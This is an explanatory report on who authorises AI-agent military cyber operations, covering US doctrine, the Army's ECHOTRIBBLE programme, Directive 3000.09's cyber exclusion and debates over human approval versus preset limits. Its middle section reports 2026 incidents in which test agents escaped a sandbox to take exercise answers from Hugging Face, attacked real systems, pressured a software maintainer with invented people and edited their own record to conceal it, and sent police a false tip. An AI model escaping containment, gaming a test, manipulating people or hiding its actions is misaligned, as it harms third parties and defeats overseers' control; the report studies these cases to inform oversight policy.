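# Human authorisation of AI-enabled military cyber operations: who decides, and across which jurisdictions

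## Military cyber operations, AI agents and the human in the loop

A military cyber operation is an action that armed forces take in or through computer networks to gather information, or to damage or protect something. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) gives the US definition of cyberspace, which includes the internet, telephone networks, computer systems and the small processors inside other machines, so the battlefield can include a railway signal as well as a headquarters server. The United States began building a dedicated cyber force in 2012, and the force had 133 teams by 2023. Cyber operations now accompany ordinary military campaigns. US Cyber Command, which directs the US operations, says it has recently worked alongside other forces in places including South America, the Middle East and the Indo-Pacific.

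A force begins an offensive cyber operation on its own initiative, to gain access to an adversary's computer systems or data or to disrupt, degrade or destroy them. A defensive cyber operation finds, stops or removes a threat to systems that the force is responsible for protecting. Espionage copies information and leaves the system running, ideally unnoticed. Espionage and sabotage are hard to tell apart inside a network, because both require access first and may involve much the same activity for a long time. The Pentagon's cyber policy chief, Sutton (2026), in *On CYBERCOM Posture*, told a House committee that Chinese hackers had gone well beyond traditional espionage and were placing the means of disruption inside American infrastructure, ready for a later conflict. Sabotage differs from espionage in its cyber effect, meaning the disruption, alteration or destruction that an operation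 causes, as distinct from gaining access or collecting information, so an official who approves an intrusion to collect intelligence has not also approved an effect.

The current US doctrine on how such operations run dates from December 2022. It is unclassified, but DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’* (2023) noted that only people with a defence access card can read it. The usual stages of an operation are publicly known, however. The first is planning, in which staff choose a target, work out what else depends on it and decide what they want to do to it. The second is access, when the intruder gains a foothold on a machine in or near the target's network. This machine is rarely the target itself, so the third stage is movement through the network, often slow, as the intruder learns the layout and works towards the target.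 The fourth is the effect. An earlier edition of the doctrine, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine* (2014), required planners to set its extent and duration, so that an attack degrades, disrupts or destroys a target "by a specified level for a specified time". The last stage is withdrawal, when the intruder removes tools and traces, or deliberately leaves a way back in. An espionage operation can include every stage except the effect.

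Armies have long automated parts of the sequence, but AI agents are a different kind of automation. An agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal with little or no human input between them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes the usual construction as a large language model joined to a planning loop, memory, software tools and feedback on its results. Older attack software followed instructions a programmer had written in advance, whereas an agent observes where it is, picks a next step, checks what happened and adjusts. Whoever approves an agent's launch therefore approves a goal and some limits, because the list of steps does not exist yet. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, by Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues at the US Army's cyber institute, dates the first documented autonomous cyber attack to September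 2025 and argues that the means of controlling such systems have fallen behind what the systems can do.

### Three positions and three jobs

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from the debate about weapons. *Human vs. Machine*, a Cipher Brief essay on drone warfare in Ukraine, gives the standard definitions, which depend on whether a system may select a target and apply force without a person's authorisation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes cyber systems, but people also use these terms for cyber operations, and the terms fit fairly well.

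- **Human in the loop:** the system cannot take the action until a person approves it. An agent guarding an army network detects a supply clerk's laptop sending files to an unfamiliar server at three in the morning. It sends the analyst on duty a request to cut the laptop off, and the laptop stays connected until the analyst agrees.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The same agent cuts the laptop off at once. The analyst sees this on a screen and can reconnect it, or halt the agent if it starts disconnecting half the depot.
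- **Human out of the loop:** the system acts with no person approving or supervising at the time. A force plants an agent in an adversary's closed network, which has no link to the outside, with the instruction to wipe a certain file wherever it turns up. Nobody can watch the agent or call it back.

Officials are often vaguer than this. DefenseScoop reported that Brandon Pugh, the US Army's principal cyber adviser, described a project to let detection agents respond "in conjunction with a human operator, or perhaps in the future, even autonomously". "In conjunction with" could mean that the operator must approve a response first, or only that the operator is present.

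A missile has one obvious moment of release, but a cyber operation has many decision points, a difference that the weapons vocabulary obscures. Decision points are steps at which someone must choose whether and how the operation continues, and the human's role can differ at each one. A commander might let an agent move freely through a network for a week but require it to stop and wait for approval before it damages anything. A reader told that an operation "has a human in the loop" therefore learns little without knowing at which step.

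People also use "human in the loop" for three different jobs. Approving means consenting to an action before it happens, and the official or body whose consent a step requires is its approval authority. Supervising means watching the system as it acts, with a working way to stop it. Being answerable means having to account for what happened and bear the consequences. If the agent in the second example cuts off a field hospital's terminal by mistake, nobody has approved that action. The analyst was supervising, perhaps with forty other alerts on the screen. The colonel who put the agent on the network on those terms is answerable, even if off duty at the time.

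Humans remain answerable for an AI agent's actions however far they are from its decisions, so answerability is easy to promise. Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, who commands Army Cyber Command, said of its agents that "humans are all responsible for risk", in a speech covered in DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. Read narrowly, his statement establishes who answers for an agent, but not who approves its actions, or whether anyone does. The Cipher Brief essay argues that accountability cannot rest on an operator's final click under fire, because engineers and commanders have by then largely determined how much control the operator has through the way they built the system.

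### Where military use stood in late 2026

Cyber Command requested 5 million dollars for a programme called "AI for Cyber Operations" in fiscal 2026 and 138 million in fiscal 2027, nearly 28 times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026). The multiple is a little misleading because the first sum was start-up money moved from the command's operations budget, as MeriTalk reported, within a research request of 1.3 billion dollars, and the command had already had an AI task force since 2024. It expects to need 124 million in fiscal 2028, then 50 million and 47 million, which looks like the cost of building something and then running it.

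Most of what the command wants to buy would help people do their present work faster. For offence, the budget documents list "AI enabled target development, automated planning, and mission dependency analysis" (the study of what relies on what). For defence, they list quicker analysis of malicious software. They mention agents only under shared foundations, alongside model training and quality assurance. In testimony in April, Sutton similarly described AI taking over activities "in lower risk areas" so that specialists could concentrate on harder ones. Even if no agent ever acts alone, faster target development directly affects authorisation because it gives the same number of approvers more proposed targets to consider.

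It is also unclear whether anyone has a full list of the AI agents and pilot projects an approval rule would cover. When Cyber Command appointed a new chief AI officer in September, an official told Matishak that "everyone is doing their own 'home brew' thing" (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*).

The Army's ECHOTRIBBLE programme goes well beyond analysis. In June 2026 Army Cyber Command and a partner, the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center, invited companies to Augusta, Georgia, to hear about a tool that would move through computer infrastructure on its own, "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets". Companies sent in 65 papers, five presented in October, and the assessors chose one bid on 8 October, as *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE* (Stanciuc, 2026) established from public records. The organisers have not named the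 winner. Their slides scheduled a prototype for around 23 November, about six months after the start of work. The contract was still to come in October, so that date was probably unachievable. Even so, the plan is much more ambitious than the command's earlier roadmap, which began in 2023 and, according to the US Army's *Forging the Future*, projected semi-autonomous agents by 2033.

One slide shows how the software would arrive on a laptop, find the other devices on the same network and produce copies of itself adapted to an iPad, an Apple desktop and a Windows PC. A person would supply the access, and the agent would handle the movement phase. The agents would destroy themselves once the task was complete, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents*.

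The effect is the vaguest part. Biddle (2026), in *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies*, obtained a question-and-answer paper for vendors in which the command described the programme as "primarily focused" on offensive missions. The command explained that neutralising might mean disabling a threat, permanently or temporarily, or "deleting the threat from the target". Authorising a temporary outage is very different from authorising a deletion, which may be permanent. The earlier edition of the US doctrine called for a level and a duration, and "neutralize" specifies neither, so an official who approved a mission described only by that word would not know what they had approved.

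The documents contain little about human approval. The public event page includes the requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". According to Biddle's report, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026), soldiers could programme the agents with "predefined triggers" for what and where to attack, the software must be capable of "Self-Directed Behavior", and it would report back as little as possible to avoid detection. The summary mentions no step at which an agent must wait for human approval. Army Cyber Command did not answer Biddle's questions about safeguards.

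This is weaker evidence than it may look, because papers written to attract bidders are not operational orders, where an approval rule would more naturally appear. "Minimal" oversight still means some oversight, and humans decide the triggers before launch. Eubank said that same month that the command was constantly refining human oversight of AI, as reported in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026). But an agent that stays silent to avoid discovery, or that works in a network with no outside connection, cannot conveniently ask permission partway through an operation. If the Army builds what it described, the launch may be the last practical moment for a person to say no.

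Hyrum Anderson, who heads the AI security firm Abundant, told The Intercept he worried about how an AI agent would reach its target: "The target may well be hit. But what path will it take?" He gave the example of an agent that passes through an American water utility, because the adversary has been operating from there, and takes down the utility as well.

### An example operation

In a hypothetical case, an adversary's army is moving fuel and ammunition towards a border, and a state's cyber command wants to slow it down. The command proposes using an AI agent to disable the logistics software that the army uses to book trains and track its loads.

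The country's civilian rail operator runs its own traffic on the same software. The command reaches that software through a server it has rented in a third state (a country that is neither the acting state nor the adversary, but whose territory or infrastructure the operation touches). That country's government knows nothing about it. The working login came from an ally, whose intelligence service has been using it for months to read the army's movement orders.

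Each phase can go wrong. If the planners, or the AI tool that maps dependencies for them, overlook the rail operator, every later approval will be based on false information. Using the login for sabotage may expose it, and the ally would then lose its source. During movement, the agent picks its own path and may copy itself onto machines that only the railway uses. In the effect phase, "disable" could mean freezing the army's booking screens for six hours or erasing the database behind them, which would delay ammunition as well as food and commuters, perhaps for weeks. After withdrawal, traces may remain on the rented server, where the third state's police could find them.

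Before anyone can authorise or refuse this operation, someone has to settle how authorisation works. This includes which decisions need a person and which the agent can take within preset limits. It also includes whether that person should be the operator on shift, the commander, or a minister who has never seen the network. The state must also establish whose consent it needs abroad, since one country lent the key and another is hosting the server without knowing it.

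## Why a human decision is proposed as a safeguard, and the case against relying on it

Proponents give four reasons for making an AI agent wait for a person's approval. A person can judge civilian harm in context, foresee how an adversary will react, be held responsible for the decision, and stop software from going beyond its target. Each of these requires something different of the person, so an approval rule can achieve one without helping with another. Critics argue that people exercise better control by setting limits beforehand, and that last-minute approval is often the weakest control available.

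### Judging civilian harm

An agent works towards its goal, but a person may notice something else that matters. Scherrenburg, in *Human Oversight in AI-Driven Defence*, describes an operator weighing civilian safety, international rules and the mission against each other, and warns that automated decisions become risky when something happens that the preset parameters do not cover. In the railway operation, suppose that two hours before the agent freezes the army's booking screens, the rail operator starts evacuating a flooded town on the same line. The agent's instructions do not mention floods, but an officer who has seen the news would postpone the freeze.

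The law of war also places a duty of care on those who plan or decide an attack, and some commanders take this to mean that a person must make the final judgement. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) quotes the British air marshal Brian Burridge as saying that the law expects this judgement to come from the person "at the end of the delivery chain".

There is some evidence that current agents judge context badly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic reported that when researchers later edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater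 chance of real harm but still attacked. However, the model had started from false information, and in some of the cases Claude tried to stop the task.

A person who knew the systems were real would have ended these tests at once. But the people running them presumably thought, like Claude, that the tests were isolated. An approver relying on the same description of the set-up would have let Claude continue. The argument from judgement therefore depends on the approver knowing something the agent does not, or at least having a separate way to check that description.

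### Anticipating the adversary's reaction

An adversary that finds an intruder in its network has to guess whether the intruder is there to spy or to sabotage, and the guess depends heavily on the political situation. An intrusion that might look like routine spying in a quiet month could look like the start of an invasion when tensions are high.

An agent can check whether its login still works, but it lacks information about secret diplomacy, such as a foreign minister's planned trip to ceasefire talks, unless someone supplies it. Governments have good reason not to put that information into software they are about to plant in an enemy's network, so even a more capable agent would lack it.

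Similarly, researchers at the Institute for National Strategic Studies, a research centre at the US National Defense University, recommend prior approval for "commitment-sensitive decisions", where escalation and legal clarity matter most, and supervision where speed matters more.

This argument rests more on reasoning than on cases, because cyber operations have rarely provoked an armed response. The risk that any one operation will do so is probably small, but it would be much larger in a network that the adversary also uses to command nuclear weapons, where there might be little time to explain a mistake. The risk also begins before any damage, since the adversary may discover the intruder during the access or movement phase. An approval that covers only the effect comes too late to address this earlier risk.

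### Having someone who chose

After an operation goes wrong, an inquiry needs to establish what someone knew and why they went ahead. A specific approval leaves a record of both. Without one, the commander can say they never chose the railway's machines as targets, and the programmer can say they only wrote the planning software. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, in which people contributed to the harm but none of them made the choice that caused it.

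Expecting an inquiry may also make an approver more careful. A colonel who will have to explain the decision has a reason to ask who else uses the booking software. This only works if the approver has the time and standing to refuse, because otherwise the approval mostly moves the blame to whoever was on shift.

### Keeping the operation within its target

On 27 June 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that looked like ransomware but destroyed data. It entered through updates to an accounting package that many Ukrainian companies used for their taxes, then copied itself from machine to machine without further instructions. Within hours it had spread beyond Ukraine through the networks of multinational companies. It crippled the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck, and also reached Rosneft, the Russian state oil company. A White House assessment put the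 damage at about 10 billion dollars.

NotPetya is a better argument for containment than for human approval, because somebody presumably approved its release. It is not publicly known whether the officers misjudged how far it would spread or did not care. Requiring approval before it entered each new network would have contained it only if the program could pause and contact its operators. A limit in the code would have been simpler. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges and came to light in 2010, infected roughly 100,000 computers, but its makers had designed it to damage only a particular arrangement of industrial equipment.

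NotPetya followed fixed instructions. In 2026, AI agents went beyond their targets by choosing to do things that nobody had asked for.

In July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit software flaws by itself. The company had reduced the models' refusals and put them in an isolated environment without direct internet access. The models escaped, inferred that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to the exercises, and took answers from its production database. OpenAI (2026) called them "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. OpenAI's security team noticed the activity internally, and Hugging Face's team detected and stopped it on their own systems.

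A person could not realistically have approved every action. The agents carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The recorded events alone average about six a minute over 48 hours.

A single human approval step at the boundary of the test environment would have been enough in principle, since any employee would have refused a request to break into another company. The difficulty was getting the agents to ask. They got round OpenAI's existing block on leaving the environment, so they might also have got round an approval step in the same software. It would probably have been better to require a human decision before the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that OpenAI's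 training may have encouraged the behaviour, because models sometimes received rewards after exploiting their surroundings when their proper tools failed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in the same month, after deliberately giving its agents internet access. It ran one security exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among the 43 runs that used Mythos 5.

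In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer, who had no part in the test, refused, so the need for human approval did stop the agent. But when someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A military approver who knows an operation only through the agent's own reports would be badly placed to notice similar manipulation or concealment.

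AISI shut everything down within about an hour of the first alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. The alert came from general security monitoring because nobody had set up live monitoring of the tests.

The incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) were less serious. Claude models ran commands on an outside server through a basic software flaw, and got round restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, a model practising tasks on random web pages sent Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide, which the police system marked as spam. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts,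 entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. A rule that a person must approve anything the model sends to an outside website would have caught the tip with little extra work.

None of these incidents was a military operation, and they do not show how often agents misbehave. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to hacking, and found only the four break-ins at that level of severity. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is less reassuring for armed forces, because they would be telling an agent to carry out cyberattacks, probably with its refusals removed.

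### The case for setting limits beforehand

Michael Santoro, a management professor, makes the most direct case against last-minute approval in "Designing Lethal Decisions", an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute. In Santoro's example, soldiers receive a report linking a threat to a white van, then see a white van that could contain explosives or a family. They look for clues in how it moves and what is nearby. Santoro argues that if those clues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can in principle build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is relying on intuition while tired and frightened.

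Any rule for stopping vans will miss some real threats or harm some innocent people, and reducing one error tends to increase the other. Santoro thinks commanders and political leaders should set this balance in advance, because operators under pressure will each set it differently. Operators would still watch for signs that the whole system is going wrong. Santoro also thinks accountability problems can be solved, because military justice already distinguishes honest mistakes from negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, and could apply the same distinctions to engineers, buyers and commanders.

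One objection is that war produces situations no designer foresaw. Santoro replies that a single hurried person is unlikely to do better in a situation too strange for a model trained on extensive data.

A sceptical commander might answer that a person can stop and ask somebody else. Designers could tell an agent to do the same in unfamiliar situations, but the 2026 incidents suggest that agents do not reliably recognise them. Santoro's claim that the operator knows no more than the machine is also true only of some approvers, such as an analyst looking at the agent's own screen. A minister who has read the diplomatic cables knows more, as does a liaison officer who is aware that an ally is using the same login.

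The philosophical case against relying on a human decision starts from the idea that people can control an action without approving it at the time. A commander who forbids troops to fire beyond a ridge controls where they shoot even when the commander is asleep. In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two influential conditions for meaningful human control. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant reasons of the people who design and use it, so that it would act differently if those reasons changed. The second, tracing, is that at least one of those people understands what the system can do and recognises their own responsibility for its effects.

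A commander can meet both conditions without anyone pressing a button during the operation, and pressing a button without understanding the system meets neither. Suppose the commander in the railway operation restricts the agent to the army's booking accounts, allows it to freeze them for six hours and forbids deletion. If the agent keeps to those limits, the commander has controlled the freeze and is responsible for it, even if asleep when it happens.

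That condition is hard to meet. OpenAI's models and the model that wrote to the police tracked only their immediate task, not what their operators cared about. Limits set in advance can therefore fail because the agent breaks them, as at OpenAI, or because nobody thought of the right one, as with the police form. Such failures weaken the case that a commander controls the agent more than the case that the commander is responsible for what it does, since after 2026 a commander can hardly say that an agent leaving its assigned network was unforeseeable.

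DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, reaches a similar position by criticising the term "human in the loop". A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. Similarly, a force could meet almost any demand for a human in the loop by defining the loop to include the launch. DiNapoli also objects that the phrase sets no standard for how much the human must contribute, and that it draws attention away from the people who shaped the decision earlier. DiNapoli proposes that the Pentagon instead require meaningful human control of targeting, through different means at different stages.

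### Putting intent into the planning

In Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026), Elise Annett and James Giordano of the National Defense University argue that by the time an AI system asks someone to approve a strike, it may already have ranked the targets and positioned the forces. The approver can then choose only from the options that remain. Requiring human approval of every intermediate step would restore the choice but lose the speed that made AI attractive. They therefore propose translating the commander's intent into constraints and priorities that apply throughout the process.

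They express this as a formula in which an agent's behaviour, A(f), combines slow and fast components. The slow ones include the mission's purpose and policy limits, and the fast ones are reactions to local events. A weighting function, W(f), preserves the slow components and strengthens or dampens the fast ones depending on the circumstances. Applying W(f) to A(f) gives the governed behaviour, S(f).

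This is closer to an analogy than to a design. Annett and Giordano do not explain how to measure the "frequency" of an agent's decisions, and they report no test. They also use S(f) inconsistently, for the resulting behaviour in the text but for supervisory constraints in a caption.

Their diagnosis is more useful than the formula. The most important choice in the railway operation may have been to attack the booking software, when the army's fuel depots might have had an ordering system that no civilian used. If an AI planning tool dropped the depots from the list, a minister who sees only the railway plan cannot put them back. An instruction to delay ammunition without stopping passenger trains would have helped earlier, while both options were open. Even so, the researchers have not given up on human approval. A companion article from the Institute for National Strategic Studies includes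 mandatory human checks among its mechanisms, and warns that passive oversight and diffuse responsibility are the most dangerous conditions.

### What changes when the weapon is software

Much of this debate concerns missiles and drones, and some of it applies poorly to cyber operations. A force cannot reverse an explosion, but it can often reverse a cyber effect, especially on its own network. The US Army wants this ability in Project Griffin, its pilot programme for defensive agents. DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists requirements that include an "undo" function for the agents' commands and a "master kill switch" that stops pending actions at higher tiers within seconds. When an analyst can undo a mistake within minutes, the agent has little need for prior approval, except on systems where a mistake lasting a few minutes could hurt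 someone.

Undoing an effect on an adversary's network is much less certain. The force may have lost its access by then, and restoring the booking screens does not make up for the cancelled trains. Maersk rebuilt its network in about ten days after NotPetya and still estimated its losses at up to 300 million dollars. The adversary will also still know that someone was inside its railway system.

Cyber effects can also spread further than physical ones. Physics limits a bomb's blast radius, so whoever approves an air strike knows roughly the worst it can do. An agent that copies itself has no such limit unless someone builds one in. Approval at launch is therefore a weaker safeguard for such an agent than for a bomb, which makes built-in limits more important.

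The final check before a cyber attack is also less informative than the one before a drone strike, because the operator sees a list of machine names rather than a video in which a child may walk into view. Staff are more likely to discover that a hospital depends on one of those machines during planning, when they have time to trace the connections. But an offensive cyber operation rarely has to take effect within seconds. An intruder who has spent weeks reaching the railway software can usually wait another hour for an answer. The time pressure on Santoro's operator is more typical of cyber defence.

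The risk of escalation is the best reason to require approval at the moment of action in an offensive operation. The political situation can change overnight, and a well-chosen approver will know about changes that the agent has no information on. An approval given three weeks earlier could not take them into account. The same reasoning applies when an agent is about to enter a network that the adversary would regard as far more sensitive than the one the agent is already in.

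Concern for civilians is a reason to seek approval at that moment if the effect could cause serious harm or would be hard to reverse, provided the approver has time and an independent source of information. Without those, the approver adds little, and commanders would protect civilians better by narrowing what the agent may do.

Accountability requires a named person who understood the agent, set its limits and accepted the risk of launching it, with a record to prove it, but it does not require approval at the moment of action. The need for containment is also mainly a reason to set limits in advance, monitor the agent live and have a way to stop it. AISI similarly concluded from its own incident that containment should not depend on a model's own compliance with its boundaries. A person can usefully decide whether an agent may cross a boundary, but a mechanism outside the agent's control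 has to block it until the person decides.

In the railway operation, the agent could choose its route between machines on an approved list without asking anyone. It would have to stop before freezing the booking screens, so that someone who knew about the flood and Thursday's talks could decide whether to proceed. If the agent could not contact anyone from inside the network, the command would have to approve the freeze before launch, for a short period only, and accept that it could not call the agent back if the talks went well.

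## What existing rules require of a human, and where cyber operations are exempt

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, does not require a human in the loop and does not cover cyber operations. American officials still often cite it when they promise to keep a human in the loop. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* (June 2026), a Defense Department official maintained that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". In the railway operation, the directive would not stop the command from letting the agent freeze the booking screens without asking anyone.

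### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The 2023 version of the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon has deliberately left "appropriate" open. In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called the word flexible and said the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

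The judgment can come well before the weapon acts. Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive, explains in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the drafters deliberately left out the words "human in the loop", and describes the requirement as an informed human decision before the use of force. One example is the Phalanx gun, which has protected US Navy ships since 1980. An operator normally controls it directly, but can switch it to engage missiles automatically if more arrive than a person can track. The commander who authorised its use and the operator who switched modes have both exercised judgment, although neither approves each shot. Horowitz also imagines a missile that looks for its own target after launch and that nobody can overrule. It would still meet the standard, because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched it.

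By the same reasoning, an agent working silently in a closed network could meet the standard if the directive covered it and somebody made an informed decision to launch it. Making an informed decision would be difficult. Horowitz accepts that autonomy is easier to justify in a "cleaner" environment, where a weapon looks for ships or aircraft, and much harder to justify for a tank, which could meet many different situations. An adversary's network seems closer to the tank's environment, because the agent learns the network's layout as it goes.

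Horowitz would stop using terms like "human in the loop" for these weapons, but makes an exception for nuclear weapons. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The US government has consistently opposed DiNapoli's preferred phrase, "meaningful human control", because it implies more supervision than many existing guided weapons receive.

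The directive also requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a period and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or ask the operator for more input. Operators must be able to see the system's status and have clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. Many autonomous weapons, though not purely defensive ones such as Phalanx, need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces can use them. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews when there is an urgent military need, but the defence act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver.

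A semi-autonomous weapon does not need the senior reviews. It may engage only individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. If the same test applied to the railway operation, an agent limited to a list of army accounts would be semi-autonomous, while one told to find and freeze any account moving ammunition would be autonomous.

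Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives an example in which this distinction breaks down. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one. The railway operation could have a similar problem if the army moved its accounts to a server shared with the civilian railway after the commander approved the freeze.

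The human's role can also depend on how a force chooses to use a weapon. Anduril, a US defence company, has marketed its Altius drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call on whether to engage, which puts the operator in the loop. To account for this flexibility, the directive counts a weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes as autonomous. Commanders need approval to move a weapon from a use that is exempt from senior review to one that is not.

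### The cyber exclusion and what applies instead

Section 1.1.b(1) excludes "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities" from the directive. Horowitz, who then directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told reporters in January 2023 that the 2012 version had also excluded cyber systems. He explained that a number of other policies already governed them and that the department did not think a cyber requirement was necessary "at this time" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). He did not name those policies in the published remarks.

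That decision came more than two years before the first documented autonomous cyber attack. The lack of explosions cannot be the only reason for it, because the directive covers non-kinetic force (force that does not work by physical impact) when a weapon system applies it.

The exclusion exempts cyber agents from the directive's senior reviews, from the duty to stop or ask for input when they cannot keep within their limits, and from the requirement to be tested again after changes. A force could therefore replace an agent's AI model, or turn off the step at which the agent waits for approval, without triggering a review under the directive.

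Removing the cyber exclusion in section 1.1.b(1) would not necessarily fix this. Autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment are already exempt from the senior reviews, and an agent that froze booking software might qualify. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including the AI planning tool that could have dropped the fuel depots from the target list. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat target-selection software as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon did so but kept the cyber exclusion, targeting software for cyber operations could still fall outside the directive.

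Other rules do apply to cyber operations. Military lawyers review new weapons for consistency with the law of war under a department-wide programme separate from the directive. A legal review can establish whether forces could use a tool lawfully, but it does not normally determine who must approve a particular use. Lawyers may also disagree about whether a piece of intrusion software is a weapon.

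Rules of engagement, the orders that set out when and against what a military may use force, are better suited to this purpose. A commander could use them to require a named officer's consent before an agent deletes anything. Governments usually keep the detailed rules secret, however, so outsiders cannot tell whether such a requirement exists. They also usually keep secret much of the procedure for deciding which official approves an individual operation.

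The joint doctrine that guides planners includes more than the restricted cyber doctrine of December 2022. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon had approved a new targeting doctrine in April 2026, which opened the way to more use of AI in designating targets. Doctrine can guide what planners consider before they propose a target, but a force that wants a firm approval rule would do better to put it in an order.

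The Pentagon's AI ethical principles, which the secretary of defense adopted in February 2020, apply to the department's AI in general, so they cover cyber agents. Personnel must exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain responsible for how they use AI. The department must also be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways.

This last principle is specific enough to check. An ECHOTRIBBLE agent that reported as little as possible to avoid detection would probably fail it, unless the designers gave the agent a timer or some other automatic stop. But the principles don't include a procedure for approving individual operations, and their future is uncertain. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves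 AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) takes the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints.

### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and requires a review every year. The update must ensure that the AI systems the Pentagon adopts respect "the chain of command and operational authorities". The paragraph ordering the update does not mention cyber operations.

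It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update or whether the update kept the cyber exclusion. Anyone applying the 2023 version should first confirm that it is still in force. The defence committees in Congress should know of any change, because the law requires the secretary of defense to notify them within 30 days and explain the reasons.

The memorandum also affects cyber operations because its general policy applies to all AI that the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt. These systems must be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. An agent with a live connection and a working stop command would satisfy this definition. An agent in a closed network probably would not, although a military command could argue that it was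 monitoring outcomes by tracking visible effects, such as train delays. The words "as needed" also leave unclear how quickly someone must be able to intervene.

The memorandum defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of individuals through which authority, direction and control pass. This definition does not add an approval step. An agent launched on a colonel's valid order would be within the chain even if the colonel knew nothing about the agent's later choices.

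The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) promises "clear lines of accountability", but the memorandum's accountability clause only makes commanders and agency heads responsible for obligations concerning free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and civil liberties. It does not address who must approve an attack.

New rules for cyber agents could also appear outside Directive 3000.09. The memorandum ordered a governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex, both within the same 90 days. If the annex contains an approval rule for cyber operations, the public may never see it.

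Congress has focused mostly on physical weapons. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum, Senator Gallego (2026) asked how the update would prevent friendly fire, harm to civilians in host countries and manipulation by adversaries. None of the letter's six questions concerned American cyber operations.

### The Senate committee's draft

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act on 10 June. The draft would put "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and define the phrase in more detail. According to the Arms Control Association, systems would have to let operators supervise them and intervene or terminate their actions. They would also need a fail-safe that enables manual control, monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of the data and logic behind target selection.

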